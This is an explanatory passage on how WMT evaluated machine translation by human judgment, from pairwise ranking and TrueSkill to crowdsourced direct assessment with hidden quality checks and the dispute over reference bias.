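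On the screen above, "He goes not" beats two translations, ties with one and loses to one, so its score is 3/4. A system's official score was the same fraction calculated over all the screens on which it appeared.

Ranking has an advantage when systems are similar. Denkowski and Lavie note that two translations differing by one word may fall into the same adequacy category, while a judge can easily say which is better. Ranking doesn't help when the errors are of different kinds. Denkowski and Lavie's example is three translations that are identical except for one source word, which the first mistranslates, the second omits and the third leaves untranslated. Judges couldn't order such translations consistently, and a developer learns nothing if judges call them all equal.

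### What the rankings left out

A ranking doesn't show how good the translations are. Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011), in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, had six people compare two English–Czech systems on the same 63 sentences, with separate answers for "both fine" and "both wrong". They chose "both wrong" 110 times and "both fine" 25 times. WMT's ranking task would have recorded all 135 of those answers as ties, without showing that in most of them both translations were wrong.

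A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the systems are. Hopkins and May imagine a competition with one terrific system and three weaker ones that are almost as good as each other. Swapping two of the three would be a trivial mistake, but placing one of them above the terrific system would be a serious one. A ranked list doesn't distinguish between these mistakes.

For the same reason, nobody can use the scores to follow progress from year to year. If every system improved by the same amount, all the scores could stay the same. Online-B, an anonymised commercial service, won or tied 70.4% of its English–Czech comparisons in 2010 and 65% in 2011. It may have got worse, or its rivals may have improved. The set of rivals also changed, because in 2011 the organisers evaluated system combinations (entries that merge the output of several systems) separately.

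#### Luck and ties

Even within one year, a system's score depended on which other translations it was compared with. The organisers included the human reference among the translations that judges ranked, as a check on careless clicking, and judges nearly always preferred it. Systems that were compared with the reference more often therefore had more losses. Bojar and colleagues found this effect in some language pairs in the 2010 data. The correlation between how often a system appeared with the reference and its score was −0.433 for English–German, but only −0.107 across all language pairs.

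Counting ties as wins caused a more predictable distortion, which favored systems that resembled other entries. Hopkins and May explain it with two equally good systems, A and B. Each is better a third of the time, and they tie a third of the time, so both score 2/3. If an exact copy of B is then entered, B always ties with it, so B's average over its two rivals rises to (2/3 + 1)/2 = 5/6, while A stays at 2/3.

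Many WMT entries resembled each other because research groups often built on the same software. In 2010, with ties counted as wins, the Charles University system CU-Bojar scored 65.6% for English–Czech and the commercial system PC-Trans scored 62.1%. When only outright wins were counted, PC-Trans led by 49.4% to 45.0%. Bojar and colleagues suggested leaving out ties and dividing wins by wins plus losses.

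Lopez (2012), in *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, objected that this still leaves room for chance, because a system can meet strong rivals more often than its competitors do. Lopez preferred to start from the head-to-head results, but these often contradicted each other in cycles, where A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Of 25 sets of rankings from 2010 and 2011, 16 contained at least one cycle. The nine without cycles included all eight of the small competitions between system combinations.

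Lopez then wrote a program to find the order that contradicted as few of the judges' preferences as possible. Over all 25 sets, its orders contradicted 396 preferences, compared with 1,140 for the official score and 979 for the version without ties. Because the program was designed to minimise this number, the lower count doesn't prove that its orders were closer to the truth.

The worst case was French–English in 2010, with 24 systems. Even the best order contradicted 24 of the head-to-head results, and Lopez concluded that there was no sensible way to put the systems in a single order. But 11 of those 24 results had a margin of one judgment, and each pair of systems had fewer than 30 judgments on average. Some of the cycles may therefore have come from too little data.

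#### Long sentences and close rivals

To rank five translations, a judge has to keep all of them in mind, along with the source and the reference. That gets harder as the sentences get longer. After excluding comparisons with the reference, Bojar and colleagues found reasonable agreement between judges in the 2010 data only for source sentences of up to about ten words. The median sentence had 20 words. Denkowski and Lavie report that judges coped with long sentences by breaking them into phrases, but how they did this varied between judges and even for the same judge.

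One judge in the 2010 data twice ranked a set of outputs in which two systems had produced the same short Czech sentence, and both times gave the two copies different ranks.

Agreement also depended on how different the systems were. Kappa between judges was 0.37 in 2007 and 2008 and 0.32 in 2009, a decline that Denkowski and Lavie attribute to the growing number of similar systems. In 2011 it was 0.320 for European languages, excluding comparisons with the reference, although the organisers had by then changed how they calculated chance agreement. That year it was 0.477 for Spanish–English, where two very weak systems were easy to rank, and 0.264 for German–English, where the systems were closer together.

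Adding judges resolves disagreements less easily with rankings than with scores. If two judges give a translation 2 and 4 for adequacy, a researcher can average the scores to get 3. Denkowski and Lavie point out that if one judge prefers translation A and another prefers B, a researcher adjusting an automatic metric to match human choices can't satisfy both. Treating the conflict as a tie doesn't help, because most metrics can't predict ties.

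Denkowski and Lavie also considered a third option, in which people correct the translation instead of judging it. The editor makes as few changes as possible to give the translation the same meaning as the reference, and a program counts the changes. Editors can work through a long sentence bit by bit, and they never have to decide how serious an error is. However, the program counts a missing "not" as one change, the same as a missing "the", so the count doesn't reflect how serious each error is.

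#### A different winner on comprehension

Even if annotators had agreed more, their rankings might not have measured how useful the translations were. Bojar and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berka and others translated short texts with the 2010 English–Czech systems and had people answer yes/no questions about them. CU-Tecto, a Charles University system, came first on this test, although it had been fourth in the WMT ranking. Because the test used different texts from WMT, Bojar and colleagues asked a small group to rank translations of the test texts. CU-Tecto was again among the lowest-ranked systems, and Google's came first.

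The result resembles ARPA's in 1994, when the Japanese system with the best comprehension score had the worst scores for adequacy and fluency. The study was small, but the readers who answered questions and the judges who ranked translations were clearly responding to different things.

### TrueSkill and other repairs

WMT's organisers changed the method in response to many of these criticisms. In 2012 they stopped including the reference among the ranked translations. That year's report also gave five different rankings for English–German, each from a different formula. Hopkins and May complained that it gave no advice on which to trust. They proposed testing each formula by fitting it to some of the comparisons and measuring how well it predicts the others.

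In 2014 the organisers used a version of this test to choose between three methods, and the winner was based on TrueSkill, a rating system for games. It treats each pairwise comparison as a game between two systems. According to WMT's slides from 2015, the program represents each system's estimated ability as a bell curve, with a mean and a spread that reflects uncertainty. After each game it raises the winner's mean and lowers the loser's, with larger changes for surprising results. Beating a strong system therefore raises the mean more than beating a weak one, so a system's rating depends less on which opponents it happened to face.

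In 2013 the organisers also stopped publishing a strict order. They recalculated the ranking many times on random resamples of the judgments and grouped systems they couldn't reliably tell apart. In 2015 they began to combine identical translations before showing them to judges, then applied the result to every system that had produced that translation. This yielded more comparisons from the same work and prevented a judge from ranking identical translations differently.

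None of these changes gave the scores a fixed meaning. TrueSkill estimates a system's ability relative to the others in the competition, so a score from 2014 can't be compared with one from 2015. Ranking also took a lot of time. WMT (2016) reports that 150 trusted annotators spent 939 hours on that year's rankings, nearly three times the total for all the tasks in 2007. In their review of the first ten years, Bojar and colleagues still list low agreement, the time required and the difficulty of ranking many systems as unsolved problems. They planned a trial of direct assessment for 2016, hoping to reduce these problems.

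## Direct assessment: a 0 to 100 scale with checks on each rater, 2012 to 2015

Direct assessment, which WMT planned to try in 2016, began as a way to get usable ratings from online crowd workers. Ranking took researchers hundreds of hours a year. Crowd workers would do the job for very little money, but nobody could tell which of them were reading the translations. Yvette Graham, Timothy Baldwin, Alistair Moffat and Justin Zobel of the University of Melbourne returned to separate scores for adequacy and fluency, replaced the five-point scale with a slider, and hid checks among the translations to test whether each worker was rating carefully.

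### Early ratings from Mechanical Turk

Amazon's Mechanical Turk is a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, tried it on five language tasks, none of them translation. In one task, workers rated news headlines from 0 to 100 for emotions such as anger and fear, producing 7,000 ratings for $2. A single worker agreed with the experts less well than another expert did, but when workers' ratings were combined, it took an average of only four workers to match one expert.

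A year later, *Fast, Cheap, and Creative* (Callison-Burch, 2009) used crowd workers to repeat WMT's 2008 ranking of German–English systems. Five workers ranked the translations on each of 200 screens, for $9.75 in total. A single worker's answer about a pair of translations matched an expert's 41% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Combining five workers' answers raised this to 53%, and giving more weight to the more reliable workers raised it to about 58%, which is how often the experts matched each other.

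The weights were needed because some workers put in very little effort. The busiest worker completed 190 of the nearly 1,000 screens and agreed with the experts about as often as someone clicking at random would.

WMT used Mechanical Turk for part of its ranking in 2012 and 2013. Bojar and colleagues call the results relatively effective, but the organisers stopped using Mechanical Turk because checking that workers had done the work faithfully took too much effort, and because agreement was even lower than among researchers. In 2013, kappa between raters ranged from 0.075 to 0.324 for crowd workers and from 0.315 to 0.457 for machine translation researchers.

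One way to screen workers is to compare their answers with those of experts. Snow and colleagues used a small set of expert labels to correct for each worker's biases. In 2013, Graham and colleagues gave three reasons for not relying on comparisons with experts. Experts often disagree, so a good worker may fail to match them. Researchers may also reject a worker who is consistently more lenient than the experts, even though standardising the scores would have fixed the problem. And if researchers keep only the workers who agree with experts, agreement will go up whether or not the ratings improve.

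### The slider and the two statements

Graham, Baldwin and colleagues describe the finished procedure in *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?* Each screen shows one translation and a slider that starts in the middle. The slider has ticks at the quarter points but no numbers, and the software records its position on a 100-point scale. Workers can't change a score once they have moved on.

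For fluency, workers see only the translation and move the slider to show how strongly they agree with the statement "The text is fluent English." For adequacy, they see a reference translation in gray with the system's translation below it in black, and the statement is "The black text adequately expresses the meaning of the gray text." Workers don't see the source text, so they need to know only the target language. The instructions don't mention machine translation, in case knowing about it affects the scores.

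Workers see one translation at a time, so a mediocre translation doesn't lose points for appearing beside a good one. They also rate adequacy and fluency in separate tasks, which reduces the risk of a halo effect.

### A hundred ratings, thirty of them checks

Most jobs on Mechanical Turk are very short, but a single direct assessment task consists of 100 ratings, which is enough for the researchers to hide the checks among them.

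| Items in the task | Number | What a careful worker should do |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the systems under test | 70 | Rate them |
| Degraded versions of 10 of those outputs | 10 | Score them lower than the originals |
| Exact repeats of another 10 | 10 | Score them about the same as before |
| Reference translations for another 10 | 10 | Score them higher than the outputs |

At least 40 other ratings separate the two items in each pair, so workers are unlikely to remember their earlier score. Each task also contains roughly equal numbers of outputs from every system, so standardising is less likely to erase real differences in quality.

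A program makes the degraded items. For fluency, it picks two words at random and inserts copies of them elsewhere in the sentence. Repeated words would do little damage to the meaning, so for adequacy the program deletes a run of words instead. The number of words deleted depends on the length of the translation: one from a translation of two or three words, two from four or five, three from six to eight, four from nine to 15, five from 16 to 20, and about a fifth of the words from anything longer.

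For example, the program has to remove four consecutive words from the invented 12-word output "The committee will publish its final report on water quality next Tuesday." If it removes "on water quality next", the degraded item is "The committee will publish its final report Tuesday." A worker who compares this with the reference should notice that the subject of the report is missing and give it a lower score, but one who pays attention only to the English may not, because the shorter sentence still reads well.

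The deletions have to be this large for the check to work. In early trials, removing just two words from a long sentence often made little difference if the translation was already poor.

### Who passes

To decide whether to trust a worker, the researchers calculate how far the worker's score fell for each degraded item and how much it changed for each exact repeat. A careful worker might lower the score by 25 points for a typical degraded item and change it by only five for a typical repeat. Someone clicking at random will show no systematic gap between the two sets of differences.

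A significance test then estimates how easily chance could have produced the gap. The 2013 experiment used Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming the two sets of differences are equally spread out. The later replication of a WMT ranking used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares the values by rank. If the p-value is 0.05 or higher, the researchers discard everything the worker did.

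About one random clicker in 20 passes this threshold. Some honest people also fail it, because someone who does one task supplies only ten degraded pairs, which may be too few for a real but modest gap to reach significance. Graham and colleagues accept that honest people can fail, so they don't use the test to decide who gets paid. They refuse payment only to people who have obviously not done the work, such as those who give the reference, the ordinary output and the degraded version nearly the same average score.

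The researchers then standardise the remaining ratings and average them to get each system's score. Graham and colleagues compare two systems on adequacy first, and look at fluency only if the adequacy scores don't differ significantly. A more fluent system therefore can't rank above one that scores significantly higher on adequacy.

### The 2013 experiment

Graham and colleagues first tested the slider on fluency alone, with translations from WMT 2012. They also had workers rate the same kind of material on a five-point scale. On both scales, workers rated how much they agreed with a statement. The table gives kappa with the slider scores divided into two categories and into five. The five categories allow comparison with the five-point scale.

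| Ratings | Same rater, five categories | Different raters, five categories | Different raters, two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point scale, all workers | 0.505 | 0.160 | |
| Five-point scale, passing workers | 0.517 | 0.084 | |
| Slider, all workers | 0.496 | 0.119 | 0.331 |
| Slider, passing workers | 0.647 | 0.128 | 0.335 |
| Slider, all workers, standardised | | 0.127 | 0.510 |
| Slider, passing workers, standardised | | 0.169 | 0.475 |

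The slider alone didn't make raters more consistent. Before any filtering, kappas were slightly lower with the slider than with the five-point scale, both when the same rater repeated a judgment and when different raters were compared. Graham and colleagues suggest this is partly because the ticks divide the slider into four parts, not five.

Filtering raised the kappa for the same rater from 0.496 to 0.647. Some of this increase was bound to happen, because the filter favours workers who score repeated items consistently, and the kappa measures that same consistency. Graham and colleagues had raised the same objection to filtering by agreement with experts.

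The filter also kept just 13.1% of the workers, who had supplied 23.5% of the ratings. It kept none of the ratings of German, 10% of those of English, 57.9% of those of French and 62.5% of those of Spanish. The filtered and unfiltered figures therefore come from different mixtures of languages as well as different workers, and the table can't show how much each contributed to the difference between them.

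Agreement between different raters is a fairer test because the filter doesn't select for it directly. Filtering alone barely improved it. With five categories, filtering and standardising together gave a kappa of 0.169, compared with 0.160 for the five-point ratings without quality control. With two categories, filtering workers before standardising their scores gave a lower kappa (0.475) than standardising the scores of all workers (0.510).

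Combining filtering and standardising worked better with four categories, raising kappa from 0.174 to 0.260. Filtering alone raised it only to 0.180, and standardising alone lowered it. The benefit therefore depended heavily on where the researchers drew the lines between categories. They drew these lines differently for standardised scores, by sorting all the scores and cutting the list into equal parts, so standardising changed the categories as well as correcting for raters' strictness.

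Measuring disagreement in points avoids the problem of categories. By this measure, workers who passed the checks were fairly consistent with themselves but differed widely from one another. On the raw slider, two scores by the same worker for the same translation differed by 14.0 points on average, and by 9.5 among workers who passed. Scores by two different workers differed by 28.9 points, and by 25.2 among those who passed. Two people clicking at random, with every point on the slider equally likely, would differ by about 33.

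### Why half the workers passed the next time

The low pass rate of 13.1% depends as much on the significance test as on the workers. When Graham and colleagues applied the Mann-Whitney U-test to the same ratings instead, 35.7% of the workers passed.

Later in 2013 they collected 91,100 more fluency ratings from 536 workers for *Crowd-Sourcing of Human Judgments of Machine Translation Fluency*. This time they chose workers only by testing whether each one scored the degraded items lower than the originals, and about 49% passed. With two categories, kappa was 0.68 for repeats by the same rater and 0.37 between different raters. They didn't use the repeats to choose workers, so 0.68 is better evidence of consistency than the earlier 0.647, although the two aren't directly comparable because the earlier figure used five categories.

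The workers used eight versions of the task. Some versions showed a number as the worker moved the slider, and others had no ticks on the slider. In one version, workers judged whether the writer was fluent in English, and in another, whether the text was clearly written. One version included a reference translation, and another left untranslated foreign words in the text, which a worker who knew the source language might penalize less. Graham and colleagues report agreement for all the ratings together, so their figures don't show which wording or slider worked best.

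The checks can expose careless workers. One worker gave the degraded items an average of 87.6, the ordinary outputs 85.2 and the references 81.3, the reverse of the expected order. Another worker's averages were in the expected order, at 19.4, 41.8 and 88.8. The fastest task took 22 seconds, or 0.22 seconds per translation, and was probably done by a program. All the workers had approval rates of at least 95% on Mechanical Turk, so the site's reputation system was a poor substitute for the hidden checks.

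Workers received 50 cents for 100 fluency ratings. Those who passed the checks earned less per hour, averaging $1.61 compared with $1.86 for all workers. In later trials, offering a dollar or more per task attracted many more people whose work was unusable, and Graham and colleagues concluded that pay had to stay low. They considered this unfortunate, and suggested that a record of who had passed such checks could help requesters find good workers and so improve those workers' conditions.

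### Measuring five years of progress

WMT's rankings couldn't show whether machine translation was improving from year to year. *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2014) used absolute scores to investigate this. Nearly 1,000 workers rated the fluency and adequacy of translations from the best WMT 2007 and WMT 2012 systems in seven language pairs.

This time 58% of the fluency workers and 52% of the adequacy workers passed. Fluency ratings took 13 seconds on average and adequacy ratings 18. Assessing a system cost about $30, and low-quality workers accounted for roughly half of the spending.

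About 99% of the workers who passed showed no significant difference between the averages of their original and repeated scores. This is weak evidence of consistency, because a worker who clicked at random would also tend to have the same average for both sets of scores.

The test texts had changed between 2007 and 2012, so the researchers also had to check whether the later ones were harder. They translated both sets with one up-to-date system and mixed those translations in with the others.

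| Average score | Fluency | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date system on the 2007 texts | 64.1 | 65.0 |
| Up-to-date system on the 2012 texts | 58.2 | 56.7 |
| Best systems of 2007 | 53.5 | 54.0 |
| Best systems of 2012 | 58.0 | 56.0 |

For adequacy, the up-to-date system scored 8.3 points lower on the 2012 texts, so Graham and colleagues took those texts to be 8.3 points harder. But the best systems of 2012 had scored 2.0 points higher than those of 2007, so the estimated total improvement is 10.3 points. For fluency, the same calculation gives 5.9 + 4.5 = 10.4 points.

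Most of the improvement in adequacy comes from the correction for difficulty, which depends on a single system. In Spanish–English, the best system of 2012 scored 3.3 points lower for adequacy than the best of 2007, but the correction of 11.1 points turned this into a gain of 7.8.

The correction would be too large if the up-to-date system had an unfair advantage on the older texts. By then the 2007 test set had been public for years, and a system trained on it would have done unusually well on it. In 2009, Callison-Burch had left Google's system out of the comparison after it outscored professional translators on an automatic metric, because its training data had probably included the test data. The 2014 results don't show whether the same thing happened again, but the Czech–English scores are suspicious. The up-to-date system scored 52.3 on the 2007 texts and 25.0 on the 2012 texts according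 to BLEU, a metric that measures word overlap with a reference. Graham and colleagues also found the largest improvement in Czech–English, more than 20 points on both scales.

English–German was at the other extreme, with an estimated gain of 2.9 points in adequacy and none in fluency. The gains varied widely around the average of about ten points.

The study also doesn't show that scores from separate campaigns are comparable, because the same workers rated the translations from both years in the same tasks. If different groups had rated the 2007 systems in 2007 and the 2012 systems in 2012, a gap of a few points could easily have come from differences between the raters.

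### Repeating a WMT ranking with crowd workers

The largest test of the method replicated WMT's 2012 evaluation for Spanish–English (12 systems) and English–Spanish (11 systems). Graham and colleagues collected about 62,000 fluency ratings, of which they kept 36,000, and about 82,000 adequacy ratings, of which they kept 41,000. The pass rate was lowest for adequacy in English, where 94 of 319 workers passed. The researchers paid for 410 of those adequacy tasks and could use 192. The evaluation still cost only about $40 per system for each scale and language direction.

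The new ratings put the systems in much the same order as WMT had, and separated them more clearly. One system was significantly better than all the others in both directions, while WMT's rankings had produced no such winner. However, WMT had found Spanish–English system D better than system B, whereas the crowd workers rated B as more fluent, with no significant difference in adequacy. Three English–Spanish differences that were significant at WMT were not significant in the replication.

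More ratings normally reveal more differences, so Graham and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same number of judgments per system as WMT had used, 475 for Spanish–English and 670 for English–Spanish. Direct assessment still found significant differences (p < 0.05) between 46 of the 66 pairs of Spanish–English systems (69.7%), compared with 13 pairs (19.7%) for ranking. For English–Spanish, the figures were 65.5% and 16.4%.

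This advantage arises because a score for one system can be used in comparisons with every other system. Each Spanish–English comparison could therefore use all 475 scores for each of the two systems. A ranking judgment directly compares only two systems, so if 475 judgments involving one system are spread evenly over 11 opponents, each pair gets about 43.

However, the comparison put ranking at a disadvantage because Graham and colleagues analysed the WMT data with a sign test, which measures only whether one system beat another more often than it lost. Methods such as TrueSkill also use results against other opponents. If A usually beats C and C usually beats B, that is evidence that A is better than B, so such a method might have found more differences in the same rankings. The replication therefore shows that direct assessment makes better use of a fixed number of judgments under a simple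 test, but it doesn't establish that ranking would always need several times as many.

For both methods, the tests were one-sided, and the researchers chose the direction after seeing which system was ahead, so false differences would be more common than the stated 5% suggests. The gap between the methods remains at the stricter threshold of 0.01, where direct assessment separated 56.1% of the Spanish–English pairs and ranking separated 6.1%.

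Direct assessment was quicker too. Workers who passed the checks spent 25.5 seconds rating each Spanish–English translation for adequacy and 12.3 seconds for fluency. WMT's raters had spent 50.9 seconds ranking each translation.

Not every language has enough crowd workers, though. Graham and colleagues got so few genuine responses for Czech that they considered crowdsourced evaluation of translation into Czech impossible at the time.

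### One segment needs many ratings

An average over more than 1,000 ratings can be precise even if each rating is poor, because scores that are too high offset scores that are too low. Someone who wants a reliable score for one sentence can't count on this. For single sentences, Graham and colleagues therefore recommend a set-up they worked out in 2015, in which many people rate the same translation instead of each rating a different one.

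The 2013 figures give a rough idea of how many ratings this takes. Scores by different workers who had passed the checks differed by 25.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 21.0. If their errors were independent, the standard deviation of a single rating around the average opinion would be

√((25.2² + 21.0²) / 2) ≈ 23 points

Averaging n ratings divides this error by √n. Fifteen ratings would reduce it to about 6 points, and about 60 would reduce it to 3. With 1,000 ratings it is less than 1 point, so a campaign can rank systems accurately even when its scores for individual sentences are close to useless. These figures are for raw fluency scores. Standardising would remove the error caused by differences in raters' strictness, so adequacy scores in a well-run campaign might need fewer ratings.

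Anyone testing an automatic metric can compare its average scores for whole systems with ordinary direct assessment scores, but checking its scores for individual sentences requires a separate and much more expensive collection of ratings.

### Can consistency replace expertise?

Graham and colleagues argue that a worker doesn't have to agree with experts to be reliable, only to be consistent with their own earlier work. There is a good case for this, since experts had not been very consistent either. At WMT, kappa between raters was only 0.26 in 2013, and raters often contradicted themselves. Experts can also be wrong. In one of Snow and colleagues' tasks, workers had to say what kind of president a sentence referred to. An expert had labelled "the Egyptian president" as the head of a company, and nine out of ten workers correctly disagreed. A filter based on agreement with experts would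 have counted that answer against them.

However, a worker can be consistent and still judge the wrong thing. A worker who scored adequacy purely by length, giving longer translations higher scores, would pass both checks without understanding the translations. The degraded items are shorter than the originals, so this worker would always score them lower. The repeats are the same length, so they would get the same scores.

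More plausibly, a worker might score by looking for words that each translation shares with the reference. This worker would also pass, because deleting words usually removes some of the matches and the reference itself matches perfectly. But the worker would undervalue good translations that use different words, which is the bias researchers hoped to avoid by using human raters instead of automatic metrics.

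The checks also use much cruder errors than the ones that separate good systems. A worker who notices that a third of a sentence is missing may not notice a missing "not". Because workers never see the source, even a worker who judges meaning perfectly will penalise a correct translation if the reference is faulty. WMT's raters had complained about this problem in 2006.

Passing the checks is therefore good evidence that a worker was paying attention, but weaker evidence that the worker was judging adequacy. The best evidence that workers judged adequacy is that their ranking of the systems resembled WMT's, which came from a mixture of researchers and crowd workers. Graham and colleagues no longer needed experts to screen the workers, but they still relied partly on experts' judgments to show that the results were right. Matching WMT's ranking was also a fairly easy test, because the 2012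 systems differed enough in quality and made enough obvious errors. Later studies with professional translators addressed whether crowd workers could still tell systems apart once the translations were much better.

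## One adequacy question becomes the standard, 2016 to 2019

WMT tried direct assessment alongside its usual ranking in 2016 and made it the official method in 2017. The version that Graham and colleagues had developed for crowd workers gave each system two scores, one for adequacy and one for fluency. WMT kept the name but asked only the adequacy question. "Direct assessment" can therefore mean two scores in a paper from before 2017, but it usually means one in later work on machine translation.

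### The 2016 trial

The official results in 2016 still came from researchers, who ranked up to five translations at a time. *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) describes a parallel trial with crowd workers on Mechanical Turk. The workers rated the adequacy of translations into English from Czech, Finnish, German, Romanian, Russian and Turkish, and from English into Russian. They also rated fluency in the six directions into English. After excluding workers who failed the hidden checks, the organisers had 168,000 adequacy ratings from 735 workers and 57,120 fluency ratings from 380.

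They had planned to cover translation from English into Czech, Finnish, German, Romanian and Turkish but abandoned the plan, according to the slides *Results of the WMT16 Metrics Shared Task* (Bojar, Graham and colleagues, 2016). Mechanical Turk had plenty of workers who could judge English, but Russian was the only other language with enough.

The table compares the adequacy scores with the official ranking scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a straight line.

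| Direction | Systems | Correlation with ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Czech–English | 6 | 0.997 |
| Finnish–English | 9 | 0.996 |
| Turkish–English | 9 | 0.988 |
| English–Russian | 12 | 0.975 |
| German–English | 10 | 0.964 |
| Russian–English | 10 | 0.961 |
| Romanian–English | 7 | 0.920 |

These figures are impressive because the two evaluations had little in common. The researchers compared several outputs and saw both the source sentence and a reference, while the crowd workers saw one output and a reference.

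Some of the agreement was easy to achieve, though, because one Russian–English system, an anonymised online service called Online-F, was far worse than the others and both methods put it last. Without it, the published scores of the other nine systems correlate at only about 0.78. Doing the same for Czech–English barely changes the correlation, which stays near 0.98. The two methods clearly agreed about which systems were very good or very bad, but less consistently about those in between.

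### Half the annotation time

Graham (2016), in the slides *Direct Assessment*, argued that WMT could get good results from direct assessment in "(conservatively) half the annotation time". For ranking, WMT asked each team to complete 100 small tasks per system at about five minutes each, or just over eight hours in total. For direct assessment, Graham thought 500 translations per system might be enough, though sometimes more would be needed. At half an hour per 100 translations, 500 would take two and a half hours.

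The true figure would be a little higher, because at least a fifth of the items in each task are checks that don't count towards a system's score. Collecting 500 usable ratings would take about three hours, which is still well under half the time for ranking.

Graham also called the comparison of the two methods unfair, in this case to direct assessment. Combining identical translations had given the ranking method 569,287 pairwise comparisons instead of the expected 324,990. The direct assessment trial did not combine identical translations, but still found almost as many significant differences between systems.

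The estimate covers only adequacy. In the earlier replication of WMT's 2012 ranking, workers took about half as long to rate fluency as adequacy. At that rate, asking both questions would have taken about four and a half hours per system, so WMT could have kept the fluency question and still saved nearly half the time.

WMT used the time to collect more ratings. In 2018 it again asked each team for eight hours of work per system, this time as 16 tasks of 100 translations each.

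### Why adequacy came first

Bojar and colleagues kept the earlier rule that fluency only breaks ties in adequacy, because a system can produce fluent sentences that don't convey the source's meaning. They also suggested using fluency scores to diagnose a system's weaknesses.

The two scores could put systems in quite different orders. These are the six Russian–English systems with the highest adequacy scores, out of ten:

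| System | Adequacy | Fluency | Place in official ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-G | 74.2 | 69.9 | 2 |
| AMU-UEDIN | 73.3 | 72.2 | 1 |
| Online-B | 72.8 | 67.8 | 4 |
| NRC | 72.7 | 69.9 | 3 |
| PROMT-Rule-Based | 72.1 | 63.8 | 9 |
| UEDIN-NMT | 71.1 | 74.3 | 5 |

The University of Edinburgh's UEDIN-NMT was a neural system, a type then new to WMT that produces a whole translation with a single neural network. It came sixth for adequacy but first for fluency. PROMT's system, which relied on hand-written rules, came fifth for adequacy but ninth for fluency. When the organisers used the fluency scores to break ties, UEDIN-NMT moved above PROMT and AMU-UEDIN moved above Online-G.

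The researchers who ranked the translations also put PROMT ninth, so for this system their ranking matches the fluency scores better than the adequacy scores. One system is weak evidence, but it suggests that replacing ranking with an adequacy score changed what WMT measured as well as the method.

In 2017 WMT used direct assessment of adequacy in all 14 directions of its news translation task. *Results of the WMT17 Metrics Shared Task* (Bojar, Graham and Kamran, 2017) describes it as the new standard. Researchers again did much of the rating because crowd workers were still in short supply. WMT also dropped the 30-word limit on sentence length that it had used for ranking, since raters now had to read only one translation at a time.

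For five translation directions from English, the organisers had too few ratings to score individual sentences reliably. They converted the ratings into rankings, counting one translation as better than another only if it scored more than 25 points higher. English–Turkish had only 247 usable comparisons.

The same year, Graham, Ma and colleagues (2017) made the fullest argument for dropping the fluency question, in *Improving Evaluation of Document-level Machine Translation Quality Estimation*. They explain that the question was originally meant to counter reference bias, the tendency to favour outputs that resemble the reference. If adequacy ratings don't have this bias, the fluency question isn't needed for this purpose, and a team with a limited budget should spend the money on rating more translations for adequacy.

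That conclusion depends on reference bias being negligible. Graham and colleagues had also given another reason in 2013, that two questions should measure quality more validly than one. The conclusion leaves out this reason, which evidence about reference bias does not affect.

### Does the reference sway the rater?

Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, tested for this bias by changing only the reference. They took 100 machine translations of Chinese news sentences that each had four professional translations. Twenty native English speakers, all translators or language researchers, rated how much of the reference's meaning each machine translation expressed, on a five-point scale from "None" to "All". The raters were in four groups of five, and each group saw a different professional translation as the reference. Five more people,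 who could read Chinese, rated the same machine translations against the source.

Pairs of raters agreed more when they had the same reference (kappa 0.197) than when they had different ones (0.163). Kappa for pairs of bilingual raters was 0.190. A weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when scores are close, showed the same pattern, at 0.373 for the same reference, 0.330 for different references and 0.336 for bilingual raters. The average score also varied with the reference. The averages in the four groups were 1.98, 2.34, 2.56 and 2.74.

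Raters gave the machine translation "But all this is beyond the control of you" an average score of 3.4 when the reference was "But all this is beyond your control," 2.8 when it was "But you can't choose that," and 2.0 when it was "However, not everything is up to you to decide." Fomicheva and Specia treat the references as different ways of expressing the same message. But "not everything is up to you" leaves open that some things are, so the raters who gave low scores may have spotted a real difference in meaning. If so, the reference is at fault rather than the raters, but the translation still scores lower than it deserves.

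Fomicheva and Specia had also chosen sentences whose translations resembled some references much more than others. This made any bias easier to detect, but the effect would probably be smaller in an ordinary test set. They recommended that raters compare translations with the source.

#### The reply

Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) reanalyzed the same data in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* and found statistical errors. Fomicheva and Specia had called the difference in kappa significant because the confidence intervals, which show how far chance might have moved each figure, didn't overlap. They had estimated these intervals by repeatedly sampling rater pairs, but they drew too few pairs each time, repeated the sampling too few times, and reported a range that covered much less than the stated 99% of the results. With the errors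 corrected, the intervals overlapped.

Ma and colleagues also compared the kappas of individual pairs of raters. The kappas differed significantly in 13% of comparisons between a pair with the same reference and a pair with different references, and in 12% of comparisons between two pairs from the same category. The original kappas are therefore poor evidence of bias, although overlapping intervals don't rule it out.

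Ma and colleagues' answer to the difference in average scores is weaker. The four groups' averages spanned 0.76 points, and they argue that differences between raters could explain this gap because the personal averages of the five people in one group spanned as much as 0.97. But an average over five people should vary much less than one person's average. Judging by the ranges within the four groups, chance alone would typically produce a gap of only about 0.3 between the highest and lowest group averages. So the reference probably did affect the scores, through its wording, its mistakes or both.

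The stronger part of the reply is a new experiment in which professional translators corrected each machine translation while looking only at the source and the machine's output. The corrected version served as a second reference. Because it differs from the machine translation only where the translator found something wrong, a good translation can't lose points for wording that differs from the reference. Crowd workers rated every translation against the ordinary reference and, in a separate run, against the corrected version, with at least 15 ratings per translation in each run. A translation that suffered from reference bias would score low in the first run and high in the second.

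| | 100 Chinese–English translations | 70 English–Spanish translations |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two sets of human scores | 0.885 | 0.854 |
| Correlation of BLEU with the scores against the corrected version | 0.399 | 0.588 |

BLEU measures word overlap, so it does have reference bias, and its correlations are much lower. The human correlations are close to the highest to be expected, since scores from two runs of the same segment-level task correlate at a little over 0.9.

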